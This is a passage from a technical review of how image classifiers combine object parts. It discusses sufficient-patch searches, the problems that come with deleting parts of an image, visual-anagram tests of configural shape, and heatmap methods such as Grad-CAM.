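As before, the adding network loses part of its score and the multiplying network loses all of it. The maximum network loses only a tenth because any one part is nearly enough for the full score.

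HiResCAM wouldn't solve the problem. Its maps are (1.1, 1, 1) for the sum and (3.3, 3.3, 3.3) for the product, which look almost the same after rescaling. For the maximum, its map is (3.3, 0, 0), which marks only the head, although the network can do without it.

### Searching for sufficient patches

A real photograph has many more parts, and nobody knows in advance which ones to delete. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) describes a search for small sets of patches that keep a network confident when the rest of the photograph is hidden. The search found smaller sufficient regions than Grad-CAM did. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, used the same search to compare types of network. (The CVPR conference published their study in 2024.)

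They divide each photograph into 7 by 7 patches and look for minimal sufficient sets. If $f_c(I)$ is the probability of the predicted class on the full photograph and $f_c(N)$ is its probability when only the patches in $N$ are visible, a minimal sufficient set satisfies

$$f_c(N) \ge 0.9 \, f_c(I), \qquad \max_{n \subset N} f_c(n) < 0.9 \, f_c(I)$$

A minimal set of patches keeps at least 90% of the original probability, and no smaller set inside it does. The program deletes patches from each minimal set one at a time, stops when less than half of the original probability remains, and counts the subsets it has passed through, which Jiang and colleagues call sub-explanations.

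The counts distinguish the three toy networks if we use the networks' scores in place of probabilities. The maximum network has three minimal sets of one part each. The other two networks each have one minimal set, containing all three parts. The adding network has three sub-explanations, because deleting any one part from that set leaves about two thirds of its score. The multiplying network has no sub-explanations.

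Jiang and colleagues call a network compositional if its confidence falls gradually as patches are removed, and disjunctive if it can rely on any of several small sets of patches. They say compositional networks consider parts "jointly", but here that means adding up evidence from the parts, which they compare to a linear sum. A network that needed all its parts together would have few sub-explanations.

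### Which networks behave which way

The study used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and replaced the hidden patches with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph. The table gives averages per photograph for some of the networks. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers. A distilled transformer has learned partly by imitating a convolutional network.

| Network | Minimal sets found | Patches per set | Sub-explanations (at least 50% of the probability) |
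|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older training | 6.76 | 7.28 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 11.01 | 5.94 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T, transformer | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S, transformer | 8.95 | 7.72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.22 | 5.77 | 468 |

All of these networks stay confident with 12 to 16% of the patches unblurred. The newer ResNet-50 and the distilled transformer are more disjunctive, with many small sets and few sub-explanations. The ordinary transformers are more compositional, and ConvNeXt has features of both. These are averages, and Jiang and colleagues caution that on many photographs all the networks use similar patches.

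The number of sub-explanations also depends heavily on set size. A set of 6 patches contains 62 smaller sets, and a set of 15 contains more than 32,000, so a few photographs with large sets can dominate the average. Set size can't explain ConvNeXt's high count, though, since its sets are smaller than those of the older ResNet-50.

To find the cause, Jiang and colleagues changed the design of ConvNeXt-T step by step. Reducing its filters to 3 positions wide, which shrinks the receptive field, lowered the count from 5,360 to 3,090. They then replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Both keep a network's internal values in a manageable range, but layer normalisation rescales all the feature maps together, while batch normalisation rescales each one separately. This change cut the count to 673. The minimal sets stayed almost the same size, at 6.56 and 6.50 patches, so this comparison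 largely avoids the problem with set size. The same two changes to Swin-T lowered its count from 7,268 to 4,276 and then to 943.

The proposed explanation is that batch normalisation lets a few feature maps dominate the answer, so deleting the patch behind one of them strongly affects it. The measured activations fit this. But distillation also cut DeiT-S's count by four fifths, and DeiT-S uses layer normalisation, so training matters as well as design. A wider receptive field went with more tolerance of missing patches here, even though it gives a network more opportunity to make distant parts depend on each other.

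### How the softmax can disguise the rule

These counts use probabilities, and the softmax can make one rule look like another. Suppose an adding network gets 3 points from each of three parts, so the full score is 9, and there is one rival class whose score stays fixed. The table shows how much of the original probability survives:

| Rival's score | Two parts left | One part left | Apparent behaviour |
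|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 95% | disjunctive |
| 5 | 74% | 12% | compositional |
| 7 | 31% | 2% | needs all parts together |

The network adds the patches' contributions in every row, and only the winning class's lead over its rival changes. BagNet, which averages the scores of separate patches, could therefore appear to follow any of the three rules. The differences between architectures may still be real, but some of them could come from how far ahead the winning class usually is. Jiang and colleagues chose networks of similar accuracy, which doesn't guarantee similar leads. Recording the class scores as well as the probabilities would help to distinguish differences in how networks combine patches from differences in their leads.

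### Confident on pixels that mean nothing to people

A patch in the 7 by 7 grid is large enough to hold an eye or a beak. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) instead searched for small sets of individual pixels that were enough for a confident classification. On CIFAR-10, their program repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal lowers the network's confidence least. The networks needed an average of less than 5% of the pixels, or about 50 of the 1,024 in a photograph, to stay at least 99% confident. For ImageNet, they used a faster version of the search. Inception v3 needed an average of 9.14% of the pixels to stay 90% confident, and many of these were near the borders of the photograph. In a photograph of a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table.

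The remaining pixels looked like scattered dots. Four people shown 5% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images named 19.2% of the objects correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. A 20-layer ResNet got 92.48% right on its own 5% subsets and 92.52% on full images. The search chooses pixels so that the network's answer stays the same, which makes the similar accuracies less surprising.

Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on only these subsets. The new networks reached 92.49% accuracy, compared with 50.25% for networks trained on random 5% subsets. Carter and colleagues conclude that the sparse pixels carry real statistical patterns in the data. But the original network's prediction determined which pixels survived, so the new networks could instead have learned the class from the pattern of surviving pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution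 Methods* (2022) calls this problem class information leakage. The training experiment doesn't show how much of the accuracy comes from the pixels' colours and how much from their selection.

*Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) reports a similar search for sufficient subsets on a vision transformer, using four random photographs and five random labels, including "shovel" and "gibbon". For every combination, the search found pixels that made the network more than 90% confident in the random label. If a sufficient subset for "shovel" can be found in any photograph, finding one for the correct label is weak evidence that the network normally relies on those pixels. Carter and colleagues' results give another reason for doubt. One ResNet-18 classified 94.8% of its 5% subsets correctly, but a second ResNet-18, trained in the same way from a different random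 start, classified only 25.8% of them correctly.

Larger regions transfer better between networks. Jiang and colleagues used heatmaps from one network to choose which regions to reveal to another, and the second network usually recovered most of its confidence. A region that is enough for a classifier to keep its label can also be small and still make sense to a person. *EXP-CAM* (2025) reduces a photograph of an otter to about 2% of its pixels, mainly the face and fur, and the classifier still gives the same label with high confidence.

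*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compared 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The average sufficient set covered about 5% of the photograph for the largest EVA transformer and one of the ConvNeXts, 14% for ResNet-152 and 24% for the Inception networks. Kelly and colleagues' search requires only that the original class stays in first place. They object to Jiang and colleagues' threshold, 90% of the class's probability on the full photograph, because 90% of a low probability may not keep the class in first place. If the class gets 0.3 on the full photograph, a set of patches passes with 0.27 even when another class gets 0.4. But Kelly and colleagues' rule accepts sets on which the network has very little confidence.

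The choice of rule may affect the conclusions. Carter and colleagues found smaller sufficient sets for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, while Kelly and colleagues found sets that were larger by 2.6% of the image area. The two studies also used different images and networks, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting. They also point out that a network can have a small set only if it classifies masked images well, so set size may partly measure how well the network tolerates masking.

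### Deleted images are unlike training images

The main objection to all these tests is that the network was never trained on half-erased photographs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A trained ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%. So most of the information needed for the task was still there, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

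In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) examined the wrong answers a ResNet-50 gave as they blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares of a photograph. (Saachi Jain is not the Jain who worked with Carter.) The model increasingly answered "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", apparently because it responded to the black squares. Its answers changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least important squares first. Once a quarter of the photograph was black, the model's answer usually had little to do with its original one.

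This can make an adding network look like a multiplying one. If deleting the head also adds evidence for "crossword puzzle", the network may change its answer even though the body and legs would have been enough. A changed answer is therefore ambiguous. We learn more when the network keeps its answer despite a strange hole, because it evidently didn't need the missing part. But this holds only if the experimenter chose the part in advance, because a search through thousands of combinations can find one that works by accident, as happened with the "shovel" pixels.

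### Retraining, infilling and other replies

Hooker and colleagues propose deleting the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest from every training and test image, training new networks on the result, and measuring how far accuracy falls. The new networks have seen such holes in training, but they are not the network that produced the heatmap, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Retraining is also a poor test of joint use. If someone retrained the multiplying network on headless animals, it could learn to classify them from the body and legs, and its accuracy could stay high even though the original network needed the head. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that this kind of benchmark favours blurry heatmaps, which is a concern for anyone using it to judge Grad-CAM.

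Another option is to include masked images in training from the start, as *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) recommends. When Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with half of the patches removed at random, its predictions changed much less when patches were deleted. But like Hide-and-Seek, this training rewards a network for recognising an object from whichever parts are visible, so it may change the behaviour the experimenter wants to measure.

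Vision transformers allow a cleaner deletion because they process a photograph as a set of patches, called tokens, and the program can leave some out. Jain and colleagues found that when tokens were left out, a transformer's prediction mostly stayed the same or changed to a related class. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends the method for the same reason. The method doesn't work for convolutional networks, because their filters need a complete grid.

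One can fill the hole with something realistic. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues painted ice and water over seals, and medical researchers have replaced lesions with healthy-looking tissue. Removing a single part of an object is harder, because an image generator given a photo of a headless dog may well paint a new head, and the classifier would then keep its answer. Large holes are also a problem, so *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) limits its infilling to half of the photograph. Beyond that, the generator often just adds another object.

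A simpler check is to repeat the test with different fills. Jiang and colleagues did this for four networks, replacing the blurred background with plain grey:

| Network | Patches per set, blur | Patches per set, grey | Sub-explanations, blur | Sub-explanations, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.28 | 7.65 | 297 | 234 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 6.14 | 6.98 | 5,360 | 769 |
| Swin-T | 8.01 | 6.99 | 7,268 | 1,374 |
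| LeViT-256, distilled transformer | 5.50 | 6.33 | 254 | 235 |

ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T still have the most sub-explanations, but ConvNeXt-T now has only about 3 times as many as ResNet-50, down from 18 times. Swin-T now needs fewer patches than ResNet-50 instead of more. Jiang and colleagues think that grey disturbs the networks more than blur does. ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T may also have been using the blurred background, which still shows an animal's rough colours and outline, so blurring the head doesn't completely delete it.

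*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) includes this kind of check in its definitions by requiring one version of sufficiency to hold under several fills. It also treats sufficiency and necessity as separate properties, which matches the toy networks. Each part is nearly sufficient but not necessary in the maximum network, and necessary but not sufficient alone in the multiplying network.

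### Joint use without arrangement

If a network's score falls to zero whenever any part is deleted, whatever replaces it, the network needs all the parts at once, but their arrangement may not matter. The multiplying network, for example, gives the same score if the head and legs swap places. Deletion can't reveal this because it leaves the remaining parts where they were, so a test for arrangement has to move the parts without removing any.

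## Rearranging patches to test for the whole

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, rearranged animal silhouettes by cutting them in two along a horizontal line, mirroring the lower half and rejoining the halves. A dog that faced left keeps all its parts, including its ears, paws and tail, and its head is still on the left, but its front legs are now under its tail.

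Baker and Elder called these pictures "Frankensteins". Baker's raw data, published as *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape Perception* (2022), cover whole, fragmented and Frankenstein silhouettes. The Frankensteins confused people but not convolutional networks, according to EEDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don’t Match Human Visual Processing*. In York University's *Even smartest AI models don't match human visual processing* (2022), Elder concludes that these networks don't see objects the way humans do. Baker, Lu and colleagues had found a similar result in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018). When they scrambled the shapes of objects, people's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before.

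A network that gives the same answer after the cut evidently didn't rely on the relation between the two halves. It may still have used the layout within one half, where the ears, for example, are still on top of the head. The cut also barely changes symmetric shapes, such as a turtle seen from above, which looks almost the same with its lower half mirrored. Samet, Kahlon and colleagues, who recorded people's brain activity as they looked at Frankensteins, note that the cut affects recognition of some shapes strongly and others only weakly.

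### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

Shuffling ordinary photographs has a different weakness. If a network mislabels a shuffled photograph, it may have relied on the original arrangement, or the cuts may have caused the error. The new arrangement doesn't depict anything, so there is no second correct label that could show which explanation is right.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, by Fenil Doshi, Thomas Fel, Talia Konkle and George Alvarez of Harvard University (2025), uses pictures whose pieces form an animal in each of two arrangements. For example, the same sixteen square pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

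A diffusion model, a type of image generator, makes each pair. It starts from random noise and removes a little of it at every step, guided by a text prompt. The prompts ask for a painting of an animal in black paint on a grey background. At each step, the program estimates the noise twice, once for the current picture with "wolf" in the prompt and once for the rearranged picture with "elephant". It then moves the second estimate back into the first arrangement and adds the two:

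$$\epsilon_t = \epsilon^{(1)} + \Pi^{-1}\big(\epsilon^{(2)}\big)$$

Here $\epsilon^{(1)}$ and $\epsilon^{(2)}$ are the two estimates, and $\Pi^{-1}$ undoes the rearrangement. Each step therefore makes the picture look a little more like a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other. The finished picture is 256 pixels wide, and each piece is 64.

Doshi and colleagues made 72 pairs from nine categories: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. Their Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which a network $f$ names both animals correctly:

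$$\text{CSS}(f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big(f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \;\text{and}\; f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\Big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Random guessing gets both animals right in 1 of 81 pairs, or 1.2%. A network that ignored the arrangement completely would score zero. It would give the same answer to both pictures, because they contain the same pieces, and at most one of those answers can be right. It could still classify half of all the pictures correctly. Of the three toy networks with an ear and a paw, the adding one and the one that multiplies totals would both score zero, because only the positional rule could tell the two pictures apart.

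People also took the test. They saw each of the 144 pictures for three quarters of a second, then visual noise for half a second, and then picked one of nine icons. The best networks come close to the human score, which is plotted as a dashed line in the paper but not given as a number in the text. The short viewing time probably lowered the human score somewhat.

### Similar accuracy, very different scores

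Doshi and colleagues tested 86 pretrained networks. These are some of the results, with the number of pairs worked out from the percentages:

| Network | Learned from | Correct label, ImageNet | Configural Shape Score | Pairs out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | labels | 55.08% | 1.38% | 1 |
| BagNet-33 | labels | 61.28% | 5.5% | 4 |
| ResNet-50 | labels | no figure in the text | 16.67% | 12 |
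| ViT-B/16 | labels | 76.35% | 23.61% | 17 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | images alone | 84.1% | 61.11% | 44 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | images with captions | 74.96% | 77.78% | 56 |

ViT-B/16 and SigLIP ViT-B/16 share the same basic transformer design and are about equally accurate on ImageNet, but SigLIP solves more than three times as many pairs. With 72 pairs, each of these scores has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so luck can't explain the 54-point gap. The team also made a larger set of 1,440 pairs and retested every network on it, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99.

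ResNet-50 solved only 12 pairs, but a network that ignored arrangement would solve none. Convolutional networks can also be quite sensitive to arrangement when their task requires it. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* (Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole, 2024) tested two networks trained to identify faces. Changing the distance between the eyes, or between the nose and mouth, altered the networks' representations more than swapping in another person's eyes or mouth did. All faces have the same parts, so their spacing helps to tell people apart, whereas a network can often tell a tiger from a turtle by the fur.

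It is less clear why the high scorers do better. Doshi and colleagues point to training that ties small parts of an image to the whole. DINOv2, for example, trains one network on small crops to match the output of another that sees large crops. But this could also have the opposite effect, because if a crop of an ear has to produce the same output as the whole cat, training rewards recognising the cat from any single part, much as Hide-and-Seek does.

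The amount of training data may also explain the high anagram scores. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested over 1,000 models on objects whose outlines had been broken into fragments. Most failed, but models trained on more data did better, and GPT-4o came close to human performance. SigLIP and the ordinary ViT-B/16 differ in both their data and their training task, so isolating the cause would take networks that differ in only one respect.

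### Raising shape bias without raising the score

Training on photographs rendered in painting styles and adversarial training both raise shape bias but barely raise the Configural Shape Score. The same is true of sparsity, which lets only the most active units in each layer pass on their signals.

Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, had found the same with an earlier measure, the configural shape index. They compared a network's internal response to a photograph with its response to an altered copy. A network scores well if its response stays the same when they shift, rotate or resize the photograph, but changes when they shuffle its pieces. The scale effectively runs from 0 to 1. The table gives the change in each measure:

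| Training | Network | Shape bias | Configural shape index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting styles | ResNet-50 | +0.600 | +0.008 |
| Adversarial | ResNet-50 | +0.511 | +0.08 |
| Guidance from a diffusion model | AlexNet | +0.382 | +0.045 |
| Sparsity | several | +0.468 | −0.05 |

Unlike the anagrams, the index penalises a network for responding differently to an upside-down church, which has little to do with whether the network uses the arrangement of the church's parts. Still, two quite different measures indicate that these methods change shape bias far more than sensitivity to arrangement.

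Across all 86 networks, the correlation between shape bias and the Configural Shape Score is 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variance in the other. Networks with a high shape bias tend to solve more anagrams, but the tendency is too weak to judge a single network by. Lu and colleagues reached a shape bias of 0.90 with their developmental visual diet, but we can't infer from that how many anagrams their network would solve.

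The Configural Shape Score also predicts some other abilities better than shape bias does. Its correlation with robustness to noise is 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. For reliance on the object over the background, the figures are 0.76 and 0.32. A network with better training may do well on all the tests, so these correlations don't show that using arrangement makes a network robust.

### Blocking the exchange between distant parts

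In a transformer, each token is a list of numbers representing a small square of the image. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token with a weighted average of information from other tokens. The model can use the arrangement of distant parts only through these exchanges, so an experimenter can block some of them and measure how the score changes.

Doshi and colleagues did this with DINOv2-B/14, which divides a 224-pixel picture into a 16 by 16 grid of tokens, each 14 pixels wide. They restricted one layer at a time so that each token could exchange information either only with tokens within one or two steps or only with tokens farther away. The class token, an extra token that collects information for the classifier, kept access to all tokens.

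Restricting tokens to their neighbours greatly lowered the Configural Shape Score and changed the class token, especially in the middle layers. Restricting them to distant tokens had little or no effect. The ordinary ViT-B/16, which solves far fewer anagrams, depended less on exchange between distant tokens. The team also blocked this exchange in four sizes of DINOv2, in all layers before or after a chosen one, and again found that the middle layers mattered most.

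The two conditions remove very different numbers of sources, though. The first leaves each token at most 13 of 256 sources, the token itself and those within two steps of it, while the second leaves at least 243. Some of the damage may come from losing so many sources, wherever they are. Allowing each token 13 distant sources chosen at random would be a fairer comparison. ViT-B/16 partly serves as a control, because it lost a similar share of its sources and was damaged less.

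"Long-range" here includes fairly short distances. Two steps are 28 pixels, less than half the width of an anagram piece, so the first condition blocks much of the exchange within pieces as well as between them. The experiment shows that DINOv2 has to combine information over more than 28 pixels, which is a much weaker requirement than combining it across the whole animal.

The network also needs information about where tokens are relative to one another. The standard ViT-B/16 adds a learned signal for each absolute position and scores 23.61%. A version that encodes relative positions scores 38.89%. Versions with rotary encoding, which makes the comparison of two tokens depend on the distance and direction between them, score between 48.61% and 52.77%. All of these networks learned from labels, so that training doesn't by itself rule out a fairly high score. The rotary versions differ by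 at most three pairs, which is probably not a meaningful difference.

A follow-up, *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), separated each layer's information about position from its information about content. In high-scoring networks, the positional information stays intact into the deeper layers, while the content of each token increasingly reflects its surroundings. A network would need roughly this to use the arrangement of patches.

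### Paint, categories and seams

The anagrams are black paintings, and many of the networks were trained mostly on photographs. A network that recognises paintings poorly would get a low score even if it used the arrangement of patches well. If it recognised each picture half the time, independently of the other picture in the pair, it would solve a quarter of the pairs, which is close to ViT-B/16's 23.61%. SigLIP may have an advantage because it was trained on captioned images from the web, which include many paintings and drawings.

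Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring networks can classify single anagram pictures, so the painted style can't be the main problem. But a network that ignores arrangement may also classify about half of the single pictures correctly. Reporting how often a network gives the same answer to both pictures in a pair would be more informative, because a network that ignores arrangement would always do so, while one that only classifies paintings poorly would do so much less often.

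Their comparison of internal representations partly fills this gap. They measured how similarly a network represents three kinds of pairs, with 60 pairs of each kind:

- the same pieces forming different animals, such as a wolf and an elephant;
- different pieces forming different animals;
- different pieces forming the same animal, such as two wolves.

In ResNet-50, pictures made from the same pieces remained the most similar through the final layer. In EVA-CLIP G/14, which solves 56 of the 72 pairs, they were also the most similar in the early layers, but by the final layers two pictures of the same animal were more similar, and sharing pieces no longer made a difference. Across the networks, those with higher Configural Shape Scores were influenced more by the animal (a correlation of 0.80) and less by the pieces (−0.70). Difficulty with painted images therefore doesn't fully explain ResNet-50's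 low score.

The test is also narrow. It covers only nine animal categories, with no objects such as chairs or bicycles, and only arrangements that the image generator can produce. Converting ImageNet's 1,000 classes to nine may also introduce a small bias. The program gives each animal the highest score among its classes, so "lizard", with eleven classes, has more chances of getting the top score than "bunny", with three.

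Seams are a more serious concern because rearranging the pieces creates new combinations along their edges, and a network might recognise each animal from these small details. BagNet is a good check because it uses only small patches. If the pieces keep their 64-pixel width when the program crops the picture to 224 pixels, about three quarters of BagNet-33's patches straddle at least one seam. BagNet-33 still solves only 4 of 72 pairs.

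The same crop cuts a 16-pixel strip from each side of the picture. A piece at the edge of one picture may lie in the middle of the other, so the cropped pictures no longer contain exactly the same pixels. BagNet-33 could have used this difference as well, but its low score suggests that the difference doesn't help much.

A network could still solve the anagrams by recognising large details rather than whole animals. A wolf's head might extend over four neighbouring pieces, about 128 pixels across, and a network could recognise the head in one picture and an elephant's trunk in the other without using the rest of either body. BagNet-33 can't rule this out, because its patches are only about half as wide as a piece. Testing a series of BagNets with larger and larger patches would show how much of the picture a network has to use at once to solve the anagrams. Until someone runs that test, a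 high score shows only that a network uses arrangement on a scale larger than BagNet-33's patches, and that scale may still be smaller than the whole animal.

### Training attention to stay on the object

Trivedy, Almalki and Latecki (2025), in *Learning Object Focused Attention*, tried to teach transformers holistic shape by keeping attention within objects. Their training images come with outlines of the objects. If a dog covers $k$ tokens, the method is meant to push each of those tokens to give the others equal attention, a weight of $1/k$ each, and to give none to the background. With $S''$ for the network's attention weights and $B''$ for these targets, training minimises

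$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha \, \lVert S'' - B'' \rVert_2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual classification loss and $\alpha$ is 0.7. Both terms leave out the rows for background tokens. At test time, the network needs no outlines.

Object-focused attention helps most clearly when the background changes. Trivedy and colleagues used an image generator to replace the surroundings in 5,000 photographs with an ocean, a desert, a forest, a meadow and a beach. An ordinary ViT-Base lost 9.3 points of mean average precision, falling to 73.6, while the version with object-focused attention lost 2.2 points, falling to 81.7. This is good evidence about which part of the image each network uses, because the version with object-focused attention depends less on what surrounds the object.

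To test for holistic shape, Trivedy and colleagues cut photographs into a grid and shuffled the pieces. The ordinary transformer's performance hardly dropped, but the new network's dropped significantly. They conclude that object-focused attention gives a better understanding of holistic shape. The drop could also have a simpler cause. The network has learned to gather information from all over an object, and shuffling scatters the object among pieces of background, so the network may no longer find all the tokens that belong together. The anagrams would distinguish these explanations, because being easily disturbed doesn't help a network solve them.

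The training target also doesn't reward using the arrangement of parts. Equal attention to every part of a dog is an average over the dog, so the target would be the same if the legs and head swapped places. Trivedy and colleagues write that people seem unable to recognise objects cut into only four shuffled pieces. But participants in Burgert and colleagues' study kept 96.5% of their accuracy with nine pieces, though on different photographs.

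The study also shows maps of the final layer's attention, which follow the objects' shapes more closely than those of the ordinary network. Unlike Grad-CAM maps, they show which tokens exchange information, not how much each region adds to a class score. Because the training rewards attention that fills the object, maps with this pattern confirm that the training worked but aren't independent evidence that the network uses holistic shape.

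### Comparing heatmap coverage with anagram scores

Doshi and colleagues don't measure how much of each object a heatmap covers, so their results can't show whether networks with wide heatmaps solve more anagrams. They show some heatmaps made with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients as a blank image gradually turns into the real one. For a ResNet-50 trained on painting styles, the maps often highlight small, textured fragments. They take this as a sign that style training doesn't fully improve shape processing. The Configural Shape Score supports that conclusion better than the maps do, because a small hot spot can depend on a much larger region.

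Another of their figures suggests a better use of heatmaps. They took DINOv2's map for one picture of a pair, rearranged it the same way as the pieces, and compared it with the map for the other picture, but the two didn't match. In a network that scores every piece separately, the heat for a given class would move with the pieces, so a mismatch could show that a piece's contribution depends on its surroundings. Both maps would have to be for the same class, because maps for "wolf" and "elephant" can differ even in a network that ignores arrangement.

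An experiment on coverage itself would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could take several ResNet-50s that differ in their training and choose photographs of the nine animals that all the networks label correctly. The animals should be large enough to span many cells, and someone would have to outline them. For each network, the researcher would draw the Grad-CAM map for the correct class from the last layer, using the same grid and rescaling. The researcher would then record coverage at several thresholds and the hottest cell's share of the total, and compare both with the networks' scores on the 1,440 anagram pairs.

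Comparing models of the same design matters because the highest scorers are all transformers, and heatmaps from transformers and ResNets may differ in width for reasons unrelated to whether the models use whole objects. Many transformers also pass only the class token to the classifier. The final values of the other tokens then don't affect the class score, so their gradients are zero and the heatmap has to come from an earlier point in the network.

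If wide heatmaps reflect the use of arrangement, coverage should rise with the anagram score, even among networks of similar accuracy. If they mostly reflect the number of local features, a network could have wide heatmaps and still fail nearly all the anagrams. A smaller version of the experiment needs only one ResNet-50 and the original 72 pairs. It would compare heatmaps for the 12 pairs that the network solves with heatmaps for the pairs in which it labels only one picture correctly. To keep the comparison fair, it would use one picture from each solved pair and only the correctly labelled picture from each of the others. If the heatmaps cover the animals equally well in both groups, their width doesn't show whether the network can tell the two arrangements apart.
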